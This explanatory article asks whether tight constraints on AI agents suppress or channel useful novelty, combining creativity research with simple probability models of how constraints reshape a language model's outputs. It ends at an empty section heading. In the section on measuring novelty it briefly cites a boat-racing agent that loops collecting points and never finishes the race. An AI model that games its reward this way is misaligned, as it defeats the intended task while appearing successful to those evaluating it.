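# Do tight task constraints suppress or channel useful novelty in AI agents?

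## What constraints and useful novelty mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. It reads files, searches the web, writes and runs code, and chooses each next step based on the results. Developers nearly always limit their agents. They choose the tools, fix the order of work, require the answer in a certain format, or decide in advance what kind of solution they will accept. Most of these limits are there for safety, cost or the convenience of other software, but they may also affect whether the agent finds anything new. That matters for agents that design molecules, speed up software or look for mathematical constructions, because their most valuable results are solutions nobody already had. Psychologists and management scholars have long disagreed about the same question in people.

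### The model, the loop and the evaluator

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. So for a given prompt, a language model is a probability distribution over all possible texts, which is how *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) defines it. A second run on the same question may produce a different answer, but often one answer has most of the probability. This is the default answer, meaning the answer or method that a model (or a person) gives most often when nothing steers it elsewhere.

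A model alone only produces text. To make an agent, an engineer puts the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, the surrounding program carries it out and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats this loop as the most basic part of any agent, and the software developer Simon Willison says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The surrounding program, which supplies the prompts, tools, memory and loop, is the scaffold. Many recent authors call it the harness, including van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), whose textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* defines this kind of agent as a language model plus a harness.

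Many of the limits on an agent come from its scaffold. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that a model does not by itself determine which actions an agent may take, what the agent sees or how its work is checked. An evaluator checks the work by scoring proposed solutions. It may be a suite of software tests, a proof checker, a laboratory measurement or a customer.

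Suppose a company asks an agent to make a slow web page load faster. The solution space is the set of all solutions that the task, as stated, allows. Here it contains every change that speeds up the page and leaves its content intact. The action space is the set of actions, including tool calls, that the agent can take at a step. For a bare language model, that is the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A call to a search engine is a particular string of those tokens. An agent may be unable to reach some solutions in the solution space. For example, if it can edit the page's code but has no access to the database, it can't reorganise the data, even though the task permits that.

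### Limits on input, process and output

A constraint is any limit, set by someone else or by the situation, on what a person or agent may use, do or produce. This definition is deliberately neutral about whether constraints help or harm useful novelty. *Creativity and Innovation under Constraints* (Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg, 2019), a review of 145 studies from management research, defines a constraint as an externally imposed factor that limits creativity or innovation. Taken literally, that makes every constraint harmful by definition, whatever the evidence shows. The review's division of constraints into three groups is more useful and applies to agents with little change.

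Input constraints limit the materials or tools available for a task. In the management studies, these inputs are mostly time, money, people and equipment. For an agent, they are the tools it can use, the documents it can open and the number of attempts it can make.

Process constraints limit the steps of the work. Acar and colleagues give as examples a formal product development procedure and rules for a brainstorming session. For an agent, the equivalent is a prescribed workflow, such as measuring the page, finding the slowest call, patching it and running the tests, in that order.

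Output constraints limit the form or properties of the result, and for agents they cover two different demands. A required format determines how the agent writes its answer, for instance as JSON, a structured notation that other programs can read. A fixed form of solution determines which answers count, for instance by letting the agent change only one function. In principle, a required format should not limit the agent's solutions, since the agent can still express any solution in it, but experiments are needed to test whether this holds in practice.

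The groups are not sharply separated. The company can withhold the database tool or write in the prompt that the database must stay as it is, and both are meant to exclude the same solutions. Withholding the tool is an input constraint, which the agent cannot break unless the scaffold leaves it another way to change the database. The prompt instruction is an output constraint and works only as far as the model complies.

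### Why novelty needs two measurements

Useful novelty is a solution that differs from the usual ones and does the job as intended. Originality and usefulness are standard criteria in research on creativity. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2012) explains why the two should be multiplied rather than added. A wheel invented today would be very useful but not original, while an aeroplane made of cinderblocks would be very original but unable to fly. Adding the scores would rate both as highly creative, whereas multiplying them gives both a zero. Simonton also includes surprise as a third factor, based on the Patent Office's requirement that an invention be non-obvious. For agents, comparing a solution with the default answer partly captures this third factor.

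Language models can also produce answers that are new but poor, like the cinderblock aeroplane. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models physical problems to solve with everyday objects. They measured originality as the share of short word sequences in an answer that never occur in the model's training data, and had another model grade quality. In answers from Pythia-12B, an older open model, 87% of the six-token sequences were new, compared with 91% in the reference answers that came with the problems. But Pythia's answers scored 0.34 out of 1 for quality, while the reference answers scored 0.91. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, kept increasing originality, but quality eventually fell. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore score novelty as the harmonic mean of originality and quality, which is low when either is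 low.

The words "as intended" matter too, because unusual behaviour can score well and still be useless for the intended task. Yang and colleagues recall an agent in a boat-racing game that earned points for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

Researchers measure novelty in several ways, and each has a blind spot.

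To measure **variety across samples**, an experimenter asks the same question many times and counts the different answers. *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a paper on prompting for varied output, describes how a test called NoveltyBench does this. A trained classifier groups answers that are effectively the same, and the score is the number of groups, so twenty rewordings of one fix count once. A second score adds up the quality of only the answers that start a new group, with later answers counting for less. The first score doesn't measure quality, and neither measures whether an answer is new to anyone else, so a model can score very well by reciting ten textbook methods.

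Variety across answers also differs from the originality of a single answer. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, examined a test in which the taker lists ten nouns as unlike one another as possible. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the models they tested, but it used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 responses. Its lists resembled each other even though the words within each list were far apart in meaning. A simple algorithm that worked directly on the distances between words scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and language models 81.1, which is a good reason to distrust any score based on difference alone.

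**Pass@k.** This is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and experimenters average the result over all the tasks in a test. The measure suits the search for rare solutions, because it gives credit for a success that turns up once in fifty attempts. It also gives credit for luck. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, ran a small model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem it scored 100%. They propose to report, next to pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of its attempts. A different gap matters more for novelty: pass@k does not register the diversity of the correct solutions, as *LUMOS* (2026), a paper on tracing model behaviour back to training data, notes.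 If the default answer works, an agent that never produces anything else gets full marks. To say something about novelty, the experimenter has to count as a success only a solution other than the default.

**Improvement on the best known result.** Open problems have no answer key, so experimenters report how far an agent's best solution beats the existing record. This comes closest to measuring usefulness and novelty together, since repeating the known solution scores nothing. But an agent can also beat a record by running an old method with more computing time, and a new approach that falls just short of the record scores nothing even if it has more room to improve. Any fault in the evaluator also affects the measure, as the boat race shows.

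### What a constraint does to the odds

The simplest model of a constraint treats it as a filter on the model's distribution:

p_C(y) = p(y) · 1[y ∈ C] / Z

Here p(y) is the probability that the unrestricted model gives answer y, and C is the set of answers that the constraint permits. The term 1[y ∈ C] equals 1 if y is in C and 0 otherwise. Z is the total probability of the permitted answers under the unrestricted model, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The result, p_C(y), is the probability of y under the constraint. The probabilities of forbidden answers drop to zero, and those of permitted answers all grow by the same factor, 1/Z, so their ratios don't change.

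In the slow web page example, with invented numbers, the agent proposes caching the page in 80% of its attempts, which means storing a finished copy and serving that. In 1% it proposes the better solution, which is to reorganise the data so that the slow database query is no longer needed. The other 19% are minor fixes. In 20 independent attempts, the probability that the agent finds the better solution at least once is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

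Now the company forbids caching. Z is 0.2, so every remaining answer becomes five times as likely. The rare solution rises to 5% per attempt, and the chance of finding it in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, about 64%. If the company also forbids changes to the database, the chance is zero however many attempts the agent makes.

The filter helps more when it excludes solutions the agent was more likely to produce. A rule that excludes half of the minor fixes but still allows caching raises the chance of the rare solution from 1% to 1.1% per attempt, and from 18% to 20% over 20 attempts. An elaborate constraint can therefore do almost nothing for novelty if it still allows the agent's default solution.

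The gain also comes with a lower success rate. Suppose caching works fairly well and the minor fixes do not work at all. Then 81 of 100 attempts give the company a faster page without the constraint, but only 5 do when caching is forbidden. A company that can make only one attempt should allow caching, while one that can make twenty, and has an evaluator able to pick out the best, may prefer to forbid it.

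The ban's benefit also depends on how it is applied. The most literal way to apply the formula is to let the agent propose anything and discard the forbidden proposals. Only one proposal in five is then permitted, so the agent has to make about 100 proposals to get 20 permitted attempts. But 100 proposals without any constraint would include the rare solution with probability 63%, so the ban only reduces the evaluator's work. It makes the search more efficient only if it keeps the agent from spending effort on the default.

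Systems that enforce a constraint while writing save that effort, but they seldom match the formula. Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that computing Z exactly is intractable in general, even for a rule as simple as a fixed length. Practical methods take shortcuts that distort the odds among permitted answers, and they don't generally guarantee that every permitted answer remains reachable. Lipkin and colleagues explain that the usual way to enforce a format, blocking forbidden tokens one step at a time, distorts these odds.

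A constraint stated in a prompt behaves even less like a filter. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by asking for one-word answers and telling it not to use the most natural word. Under the formula, that word would never appear, but it appeared in 5% of samples when the model had been unlikely to use it and in 44% when its original probability was 80% or more. In about a quarter of the failures, the instruction made the forbidden word more likely. If a ban on caching failed 44% of the time and didn't change the relative odds of the other solutions, the rare solution would come up in 2.8% of attempts and in about 43% of runs of 20. A larger model may comply better, and an engineering task is very different from a one-word answer, so this calculation is only an illustration.

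A constraint stated in the prompt can also change the "other odds", the probabilities of the permitted answers, because the model's output depends on all the text in the prompt. These probabilities can rise or fall. A ban on caching might lead the agent to focus on the layout of the data, or it might lead it to the nearest substitute for caching. Similarly, a limit can change where people look for answers as well as which answers they may submit.

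Research on human creativity and design offers three views of how constraints affect useful novelty. The first is that tight constraints suppress it, and the second is that they channel effort away from the familiar and towards invention. The third is that the effect depends on how tight the constraint is and what it limits. Acar and colleagues, for instance, propose an inverted U, with creativity highest at some middle level of constraint. Applied to agents, the three views differ on whether narrowing what an agent may use, do or produce raises or lowers its chance of finding a better and unfamiliar solution.

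## The view that tight constraints suppress useful novelty

Some arguments that tight constraints suppress useful novelty depend on how constraints make people feel, and these may not apply to a machine. Others would apply to anything that searches for solutions.

### Control, interest and creativity

In *Motivation and Creativity*, the psychologist Teresa Amabile (1985) hypothesizes that intrinsic motivation, or interest in the task itself, helps creativity, while extrinsic motivation, such as wanting a reward or a good grade, harms it. Constraints can weaken intrinsic motivation because people judge their own motives partly by their circumstances. A painter who works for a prize, under supervision or with materials that somebody else chose tends to conclude that she is painting for outside reasons, and her interest drops. Citing Pittman and colleagues, Amabile argues that interested people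 look for novelty and challenge, while people who want to get a task over with prefer whatever is simple and predictable. Caniëls and Rietzschel (2015), in *Organizing Creativity*, find similar reasoning behind the research on employees, which holds that constraints frustrate the need for autonomy and so reduce interest and creativity.

Amabile and Gitomer tested an input constraint in 1984 by letting some children choose the materials for a collage and giving others no choice. The children who chose made more creative collages, as Chua and Iyengar (2008) report in *Creativity as a Matter of Choice*. Suloff's 1997 master's thesis, *Effects of choice restriction on the intrinsic motivation to produce creative products*, describes a similar test in which two kindergarten classes made collages twice, two weeks apart. Each class chose its materials freely one time and used the experimenter's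 selection the other time. Six artists rated the free-choice collages significantly more creative.

Suloff attributes the difference to motivation, but a child who chooses her materials can also pick ones that suit an idea she already has. That advantage doesn't depend on how she feels about choosing, so an agent that picks its own tools could have it too. The finding is also not universal. In *The Effects of Structure in Instructions and Materials*, Valentine-Casertano (1993) had 40 preschoolers draw with and without a shape to trace, and with and without a demonstration to copy first. Neither the shape nor the demonstration significantly changed the number of pictures and ideas the children produced, though that count doesn't measure their quality.

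Most of Amabile's experiments varied pressure rather than materials. In the University of Michigan's *How your work environment influences your creativity*, she recalls inviting children from her apartment complex to an "art party" on either Saturday or Sunday. The Saturday guests made collages knowing that three toys would be raffled off afterwards. The Sunday guests knew that three adults would judge the collages and give the toys to the winners. Art students, who did not know which day each collage came from, rated the Saturday collages as significantly more creative.

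In the 1985 experiment, Amabile had 72 young writers each write a short poem about snow and, later in the session, another about laughter. Just before the second poem, 23 of them spent five minutes ranking outside reasons for writing, such as impressing a teacher or getting into graduate school. Another 24 ranked reasons to do with the pleasure of writing, and 25 ranked nothing. Twelve poets then rated all the poems on a 40-point scale. Every group averaged between 18 and 19 for snow. For laughter, the writers who had ranked outside reasons averaged 15.7, compared with 18.8 for those who had ranked nothing and 19.9 for those who had ranked reasons to do with pleasure. The fall to 15.7 was statistically significant, but the difference between 18.8 and 19.9 could easily be chance.

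All 72 writers used the same rigid form: a noun, two adjectives, three verbs, a phrase or sentence of any length, and the noun again. Amabile chose it to make the poems easier to compare, and thought it still left room for considerable variety. The writers whose scores fell therefore had as much freedom on the page as everyone else. The experiment is good evidence that thinking about outside rewards can hurt creative work, but not that a tight output constraint does. Amabile has always objected to control rather than to limits as such. *What Teachers Get Wrong About Creativity* (Amabile, 2023) recommends giving students freedom to explore "within limits".

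One of her early results also weakens the link between interest and creativity. In 1979 she asked university students to make collages and told some of them that art experts would evaluate the results. *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity* (Amabile and Pillemer, 2012) reports that those students generally made less creative collages. The exception was a group who expected the experts to evaluate creativity and had specific hints on how to make a creative collage. Their work did not suffer even though their interest in the activity also fell, so good instructions can apparently make up for lost interest.

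Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian (2010) pooled 76 experimental studies of stress and creativity, with 82 independent samples. The less control people had, the less creative their work was. Expecting evaluation reduced creativity only when the pressure was high. When the pressure was low, people who expected evaluation were more creative than the control groups.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Stress* (Huang and Yu, 2025), a newer meta-analysis, estimates the overall effect of stress on creativity at −0.20 standard deviations, so the average person under stress does worse than about 58% of people who are not. Time pressure and physical stress had a larger negative effect (−0.45). Social pressures such as evaluation and competition had no significant effect when taken together (−0.08), although severe forms did harm. Competition reduced children's creativity, as at the art parties, but seemed to help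 adolescents and adults. These are studies of stress, and many constraints are not stressful. A deadline is both a stressor and an input constraint, but a required file format is rarely stressful. The result on control best supports this view, because a tight constraint takes control away from the person doing the work.

It is not obvious how a constraint would make a language model lose interest in a task. Removing a tool from an agent does not change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). A prompt that mentions grading or supervision might still change the model's answers, but only experiments on models can show whether it makes them less inventive. Part of the account by Pittman and colleagues may apply even if models have no feelings. A person who only wants to finish a task takes the safe route, and training that rewards an agent only for finishing could produce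 the same habit.

### Fewer variants to select from

The argument from variation and selection assumes much less about the searcher. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works somewhat like evolution. A person produces many variants without knowing which will succeed, then keeps the best. Simonton later developed the idea. On this account, a constraint that makes the variants fewer or more alike leaves less to select from. Chua and Iyengar illustrate this with a chef who has ten ingredients instead of three. If a dish can contain any combination of them, three ingredients allow 7 dishes and ten allow 1,023.

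A small calculation shows how much there is to lose. Suppose that the quality of the variants follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The expected quality of the best of n independent variants is then

μ + c(n) · σ

where c(n) is about 1.54 for 10 variants and 2.51 for 100. Cutting the number of variants from 100 to 10 therefore costs about 1σ. Keeping all 100 but halving their spread costs 1.25σ, so a constraint that makes the variants alike can do more harm than one that removes nine-tenths of them. This holds for a chef, an evolving population or a language model that draws 100 answers. But the formula also contains μ, and a constraint that excludes variants that never work will raise it, which may more than repay the loss of spread. It also assumes that somebody can tell which variant is best.

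Chua and Iyengar doubted that people make good use of extra variety, and tested this in two experiments. In one, 100 students wrapped a small gift box using either two types of paper and two of ribbon or four types of paper and six of ribbon, with the total quantity held constant. Fifty other people rated the results on a nine-point scale. The wider choice helped only the students who had experience of gift wrapping and were asked to be creative. Their average rose from 5.20 to 5.90, which is barely significant on a one-sided test. In the other experiment, 114 students thought up advertisements for a soft drink, starting from either two or ten suggested themes. Students who had some experience of advertising and were asked to be creative produced an average of 6.0 creative ideas from ten themes and 3.2 from two. Everyone else produced slightly fewer from ten than from two, though these differences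 could be due to chance.

Chua and Iyengar think that the number of possible combinations overwhelmed the students who lacked experience. Feeling overwhelmed is human, but any searcher with a limited number of attempts has a similar problem, because a larger space usually adds many more bad solutions than good ones. Students given few papers and ribbons also worked around the limit by using more of the newspaper, kitchen foil, wire, sponge and twine in their packs.

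*Focus! Creative Success Is Enjoyed Through Restricted Choice* reports evidence against this view for experienced people. In two experiments with knitting and craft materials, experienced consumers made more creative things when they had fewer materials to choose from, because they enjoyed the work more. If that is right, Amabile's link between enjoyment and creativity holds, but a constraint can raise enjoyment as well as lower it. The participants nevertheless thought they were more creative when they had more materials, so people's sense that limits hold them back is poor evidence that they do.

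A deeper problem with the argument from variation is that it rests on the number of available solutions, while the outcome depends on which ones the agent tries. An agent that proposes caching in 80 of 100 attempts has thousands of other options but rarely tries them.

### How an example becomes a constraint

In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith showed that seeing an example can limit designers' ideas even when no one has imposed that limit. They asked student designers, each working alone, for ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some of the students also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, some of which contradicted the brief. These students tended to repeat the picture's key features, including the flaws, even when they were told to avoid particular features.

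This is design fixation. Fixation in general means sticking to a familiar or recently seen solution when better ones are available. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Howard and colleagues (2013) trace the idea back to older work on people's failure to think of new uses for everyday objects. *To copy or not to copy*, a paper on sources of inspiration in design, cites a series of studies that also found that people copy flaws.

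The brief allowed the same solutions with or without the example picture, but the picture made designers more likely to think of some solutions and less likely to think of the rest. When designers have a limited number of ideas, that can be almost as bad as banning the less likely solutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each idea has a 5% chance of being a particular good solution, and that seeing the example cuts this to 0.5%. A designer who has ten ideas would find the solution about 40% of the time without the example and about 5% of the time with it.

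Whether machines would copy examples as people do depends partly on why people copy. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* examines whether designers unconsciously conform to the example or whether its features simply become more likely to come up when they sample ideas from memory. Conformity might require a social creature, but the sampling effect would apply to any searcher whose next idea depends on what it has just seen, as a language model's does. Telling a model to avoid something may not help much more than it helped the students. In Rana's experiment, a small model often gave the word that its instructions had forbidden.

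*Exposure effects* also describes later experiments by Purcell and colleagues, who reused some of Jansson and Smith's problems. They found fixation only when the example relied on principles within the designer's expertise. A specialist might therefore avoid fixating on an example from a distant field. A language model is probably less protected, because its training text covers the principles behind almost any example an engineer would supply.

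Removing the example still leaves the search constrained, though. The University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas from others* describes an experiment in which about 120 students worked on the coffee cup or the bicycle rack. Half saw an example and half began with a design of their own, and then all brainstormed for another 30 minutes. The students without an example stuck to their own first idea more closely than the others stuck to the example. A model's default answer is the equivalent of that first idea, and it is there whether or not the prompt contains an example.

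### Unreachable solutions and growing budgets

The computational argument for this view does not depend on psychology. If a constraint rules out the best solution, neither more attempts nor a better model can find that solution while the constraint holds.

This would be harmless if developers knew where the best solution was, but on an open problem they don't. Suppose the company with the slow web page words its ban on caching loosely, and there is a 30% chance that the ban also rules out the rare, better solution. With 20 attempts, the loose wording lowers the chance of success under the ban from 64% to about 45% (0.7 × 64%), which is still better than the 18% without a ban. But as the number of attempts grows, the chance of success approaches 100% without the ban and can never exceed 70% with it. From about 120 attempts onwards, the agent does better with no ban.

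In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training programs by trial and reward), describes the same pattern in the history of AI. He argues that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook the hand-built ones. The computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Sutton gives similar examples from Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that search and learning are the methods that keep improving with more computing power, and that built-in knowledge can make the extra power harder to use by complicating the program.

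Sutton's argument applies to constraints that encode knowledge about how to solve a problem, which for an agent are mostly process constraints such as a prescribed workflow. The chess programs kept the rules of chess and the definition of a win, without which they would have had nothing to search for. Even the successful vision systems kept some human-designed structure, notably convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image. In his cases, the general method had also already won by the time he wrote, so they can't show how often hand-built structure stays ahead.

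Sutton's argument also depends on the budget. He describes decades in which computing became vastly cheaper, but a company that can pay for only 20 attempts this week may be better off with the hand-built structure. He gives no way to predict when the general method will overtake it. Researchers have since begun to test when this happens, using agents that search for new algorithms and mathematical constructions.

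## The view that constraints channel invention

Defenders of constraints start from the weak point of the argument from variation, which is that people rarely try most of the solutions open to them. They argue that a constraint helps when it rules out the first few ideas and the person has to look elsewhere. They also claim that someone who searches a smaller area can search it more thoroughly.

### The path of least resistance

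In experiments published in 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked students to imagine and draw animals that might live on another planet. They could draw anything, but most of their creatures had eyes, legs and matching left and right sides, much like animals on Earth. Ward concluded that people who want something new tend to recall a familiar example and alter it slightly. He called this the path of least resistance, which Caniëls and Rietzschel explain as a tendency to generate the ideas that come most easily. The examples people recall limit their ideas in the same way as the picture they were given in the fixation experiments.

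In *The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis*, Haught-Tromp (2016) uses a standard model of memory as a network to explain why familiar ideas come first. Thinking of one concept activates the concepts most strongly linked to it, so "birthday" brings up cake, candles and gifts. She compares people who settle for these to the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under the streetlight because the light is better there. A constraint moves the search away from the familiar ideas.

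Some constraints don't channel invention. When Ward told students that the animal they were inventing had feathers, they became more likely to give it wings and a beak. A requirement that brings a familiar category to mind can lead people to produce another familiar example of it.

### Parts that somebody else picked

The psychologist Ronald Finke tried to remove the familiar starting point. In the experiments behind his book *Creative Imagery* (1990), students received three simple parts, such as a sphere, a block and a cylinder, and a category, such as toys and games. They closed their eyes and imagined combining the parts into an invention in that category. Those three parts could make a pogo stick, for example. Judges scored each invention from 1 to 5 for practicality and for creativity.

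Finke also reversed the order. In this version, which Preis describes in a student thesis, people first combined the three parts into a form and only then learned the category in which they had to find a use for it. Smith, Ward and Finke, in *Paradoxes, Principles, and Prospects for the Future of Creative Cognition*, report that people produced more creative inventions when they made the form with no purpose in mind. In both versions the invention had to use the assigned parts and belong to the category. But someone who knows from the start that she must make furniture can think of a chair and fit the parts to it, whereas someone who has already made an odd shape has to work out what it could be good for. Ward (2001) is more guarded and regards such half-formed ideas as starting points that can help or hinder.

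The result may not be robust. A later attempt to reproduce it found no significant difference between the conditions. In a follow-up, the judges' favourite inventions came disproportionately from trials where people could make whatever they liked.

Better evidence comes from consumer research. Moreau and Dahl (2005), in *Designing the Solution*, had people design a toy from five shapes. Half of the participants chose their shapes and the other half received them at random. Those with assigned shapes produced more creative designs. According to the Rotman School of Management's account of the participants' written logs, people with assigned shapes started from the shapes rather than from common toys, and asked what they could make from a cylinder, a pyramid, a handle, a cross and a thin pole. Creativity scores alone would not show why their designs were more creative, but the logs record the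 change of starting point that the theory predicts.

The toy experiment also fits poorly with Amabile's account. *Focus! Creative Success Is Enjoyed Through Restricted Choice* notes that, in this line of research, people did more creative work when their materials were assigned, but enjoyed it less. Like Amabile, Haught-Tromp distinguishes control over a person from limits on a task, but she holds that limits on a task actively help. The distinction is less clear than she suggests, because people who can't choose their own shapes also lose some control, yet their designs improved.

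### Fewer parts or random parts?

Both groups in the toy experiment worked with five shapes, so the benefit of randomly assigned shapes cannot have come from having fewer parts. The groups differed in whether designers could choose shapes to suit an idea they already had.

Drawing parts at random can block a designer's default answer even if the experimenter doesn't know what that answer is. Suppose there are 20 shapes, and the first toy that comes to mind needs two particular ones, say wheels and a flat board. A designer who chooses her own parts will take both, but a random draw of five includes both with probability 5/20 × 4/19, or about 5%, so nearly everyone has to design something else. The ban on caching in the web page example, by contrast, works only because somebody at the company has noticed that the agent keeps proposing caching.

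By the same calculation, a good solution that needs two particular parts is possible in only 5% of draws. This hardly matters for toys, because thousands of different toys would do. But on an engineering problem with three good solutions, a draw could easily rule out all three, which is the concern behind the first view.

Surprise alone does not seem to make people more inventive. In *Incongruent Objects Are Surprising But Do Not Inspire More Original Ideas*, Ross, Agnoli and Glăveanu ran four preregistered experiments with 964 people in total. Participants saw objects that either fitted their surroundings or clashed with them, and thought of uses for the objects. The clashing objects surprised people but did not make their ideas more original. One likely reason is that participants did not have to build the clash into their answers, whereas a toy designer given a pyramid and a thin pole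 has to use them.

### A frog in a birthday card

Haught-Tromp's title refers to *Green Eggs and Ham*, which Dr. Seuss wrote after his publisher challenged him to produce a children's story using no more than 50 different words. For her own research, she asked 64 students to write eight two-line rhymes for greeting cards, with messages such as "happy birthday" and "I am sorry". In one part of the session, each rhyme had to include a noun she supplied, such as "frog", "vest" or "harp". In the other part, the students wrote freely. Three judges, who knew neither the hypothesis nor which rhymes came from which condition, scored the rhymes for creativity from 1 to 10. The rhymes with a required noun averaged 5.18 and the free ones 4.29, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

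In a second experiment, 48 other students wrote down the first four concrete nouns that came to mind and then had to use them. The averages were almost the same as before, 5.13 with the nouns and 4.36 without, so the effect didn't depend on the experimenter choosing the words or on the students having no say in them. Though obvious, the nouns were useful because they had nothing to do with birthdays, and connecting the two took some invention.

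The judges may have rewarded the required noun itself. A frog is unusual in a birthday greeting no matter who chose it, and readers may also give credit for a difficulty that the writer has visibly overcome. Hiding the conditions from the judges does not solve this problem, because they can still see the frog. Some of the 0.89-point gain may therefore be originality that Haught-Tromp supplied when she picked the words.

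Her best reply is a test of carry-over between the two writing tasks. Half the students wrote free rhymes first, and the other half wrote them after the rhymes with required nouns.

| Average score, 1 to 10 | Free rhymes written first | Free rhymes written second |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter's nouns | 3.83 | 4.80 |
| Student's own nouns | 4.14 | 4.60 |

None of these rhymes had a required noun, so the judges cannot have rated them higher for including one. Haught-Tromp suggests that students who had worked under the constraint went on setting constraints for themselves, as when one student began a rhymed apology with a hippo.

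But the better free rhymes were also the ones students wrote after a warm-up. In the first experiment, rhymes with a required noun scored about the same whether they came first (5.23) or second (5.14), which is evidence against a general effect of practice. Practice could still have improved the free rhymes, which started lower and had more room to improve. Haught-Tromp would have needed a group that wrote freely in both halves to separate the effect of practice from that of the earlier constraint. She tested carry-over only within the same task and notes that creativity seldom transfers well between fields.

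An earlier study by the same psychologist relies less on judges' taste. Haught (2015), in *The Role of Constraints in Creative Sentence Production*, asked people to write sentences about things presented either as nouns or as line drawings, reasoning that a drawing constrains the writer more than a word. The drawings led to sentences that judges found more creative and that also conveyed more information by an objective measure. The result therefore can't be explained only by judges preferring visible effort, though a sentence can convey more information without being more original. The greeting card experiments also didn't score usefulness separately, so they don't show whether the frog improved the birthday card.

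### Searching a smaller area more deeply

The second claim, about depth, does not require a constraint to block anything. Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tested it on 102 students who spent 20 minutes writing ideas for improving their psychology department. Half wrote about its education in general and half only about its lectures. A rater who did not know which condition each idea came from scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and feasibility, and a second rater checked a sample.

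Lectures are part of education, so the students with the broad topic could have written every idea that the narrow group wrote. The two groups produced about the same number of ideas, but the narrow group's were more original on average (2.33 compared with 2.18). Rietzschel's explanation is that people who stay within one part of a problem exhaust the obvious ideas and move to less obvious ones. As a hypothetical example, a student who spreads 20 ideas evenly over lectures, exams, textbooks and timetables has five about lectures, and those will be the obvious ones. A student who may write only about lectures has to find 15 more to reach the same total.

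The gain of 0.15 points is small, and the narrow topic did not increase the number of ideas that were above average on both originality and feasibility. When the students picked their best idea, those with the narrow topic did not pick a more original one. Caniëls and Rietzschel describe the same pattern in a 2014 article by Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe, in which a narrow topic led to more original ideas but not to better selection. A slightly higher average is of little use to someone who will carry out only one idea, unless the best idea improves too.

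Rietzschel found that instructions affected students' selection of ideas more than the breadth of the topic did. Students told to be original and to choose original ideas picked ones that averaged 2.64 for originality, compared with 2.12 for those told to rely on their own experience as students. The first group's picks were no less feasible. Without such instructions, people seem to prefer practical ideas, so they may discard the original ones that a constraint helped them produce.

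His review of brainstorming also undercuts one of Haught-Tromp's arguments. Brainstorming tells people to produce as many ideas as possible and to postpone all criticism, and she cites its poor record as evidence that freedom does little for creativity. According to Rietzschel, people who follow these two rules have more ideas and more good ones. He attributes the poor record to working in groups, because people who brainstorm together produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. In one of the studies he cites, the number of ideas correlated with the number of good ideas at 0.82, which if anything supports the argument from variation.

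### Ruling one thing out and pointing to another

If a constraint only bans a familiar answer, the searcher may move to the next most familiar one. The psychologist Patricia Stokes has proposed that useful constraints come in pairs, where one precludes something and the other promotes something to replace it.

Cubism, which Georges Braque and Pablo Picasso developed in the years before the First World War, fits this description well. Since the Renaissance, European painters had mostly shown objects from a single fixed viewpoint. The Cubists ruled that out and set out instead to show several sides of the object at once on the flat canvas. The ban alone would have given a painter little guidance about what to do next. With both constraints, a painter depicting a violin could no longer copy its outline and had to decide which pieces of the front, the side and the scroll to show, and how to fit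 them together. A second pair ruled out strong, natural colours and promoted a narrow range of browns and greys, which kept attention on the structure. Braque himself thought about his work in these terms, writing that "Limited means beget new forms" (quoted by Haught-Tromp).

The precluding half is the filter from the formula for p_C(y), and the promoting half changes the relative odds of the answers that remain. In the web page example, the agent finds the better solution in 5% of attempts under the ban on caching alone. Suppose the company also tells the agent to look at how the data is stored, and this raises the rate to 20%. The probability of finding the better solution at least once in 20 attempts would then rise from about 64% to about 99%. *Integrated Constraints in Creativity* (Tromp, 2023) draws a similar distinction between constraints that exclude and constraints that focus.

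All of that gain depends on the constraint pointing the agent in the right direction. If the better solution lay in the page layout, the same advice would lead the agent away from it. Anyone who can write a good promoting constraint already knows a good deal about where the answer is, and so deserves some of the credit for the invention.

Cubism and *Green Eggs and Ham* are also examples picked because they succeeded. There is no record of how many painters set themselves equally strict rules and produced dull pictures. Braque and Picasso chose their own limits, after years of painting in the style they gave up. Their example is better evidence for constraints that an expert adopts and can drop than for ones that a manager imposes.

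### Minutes and weeks

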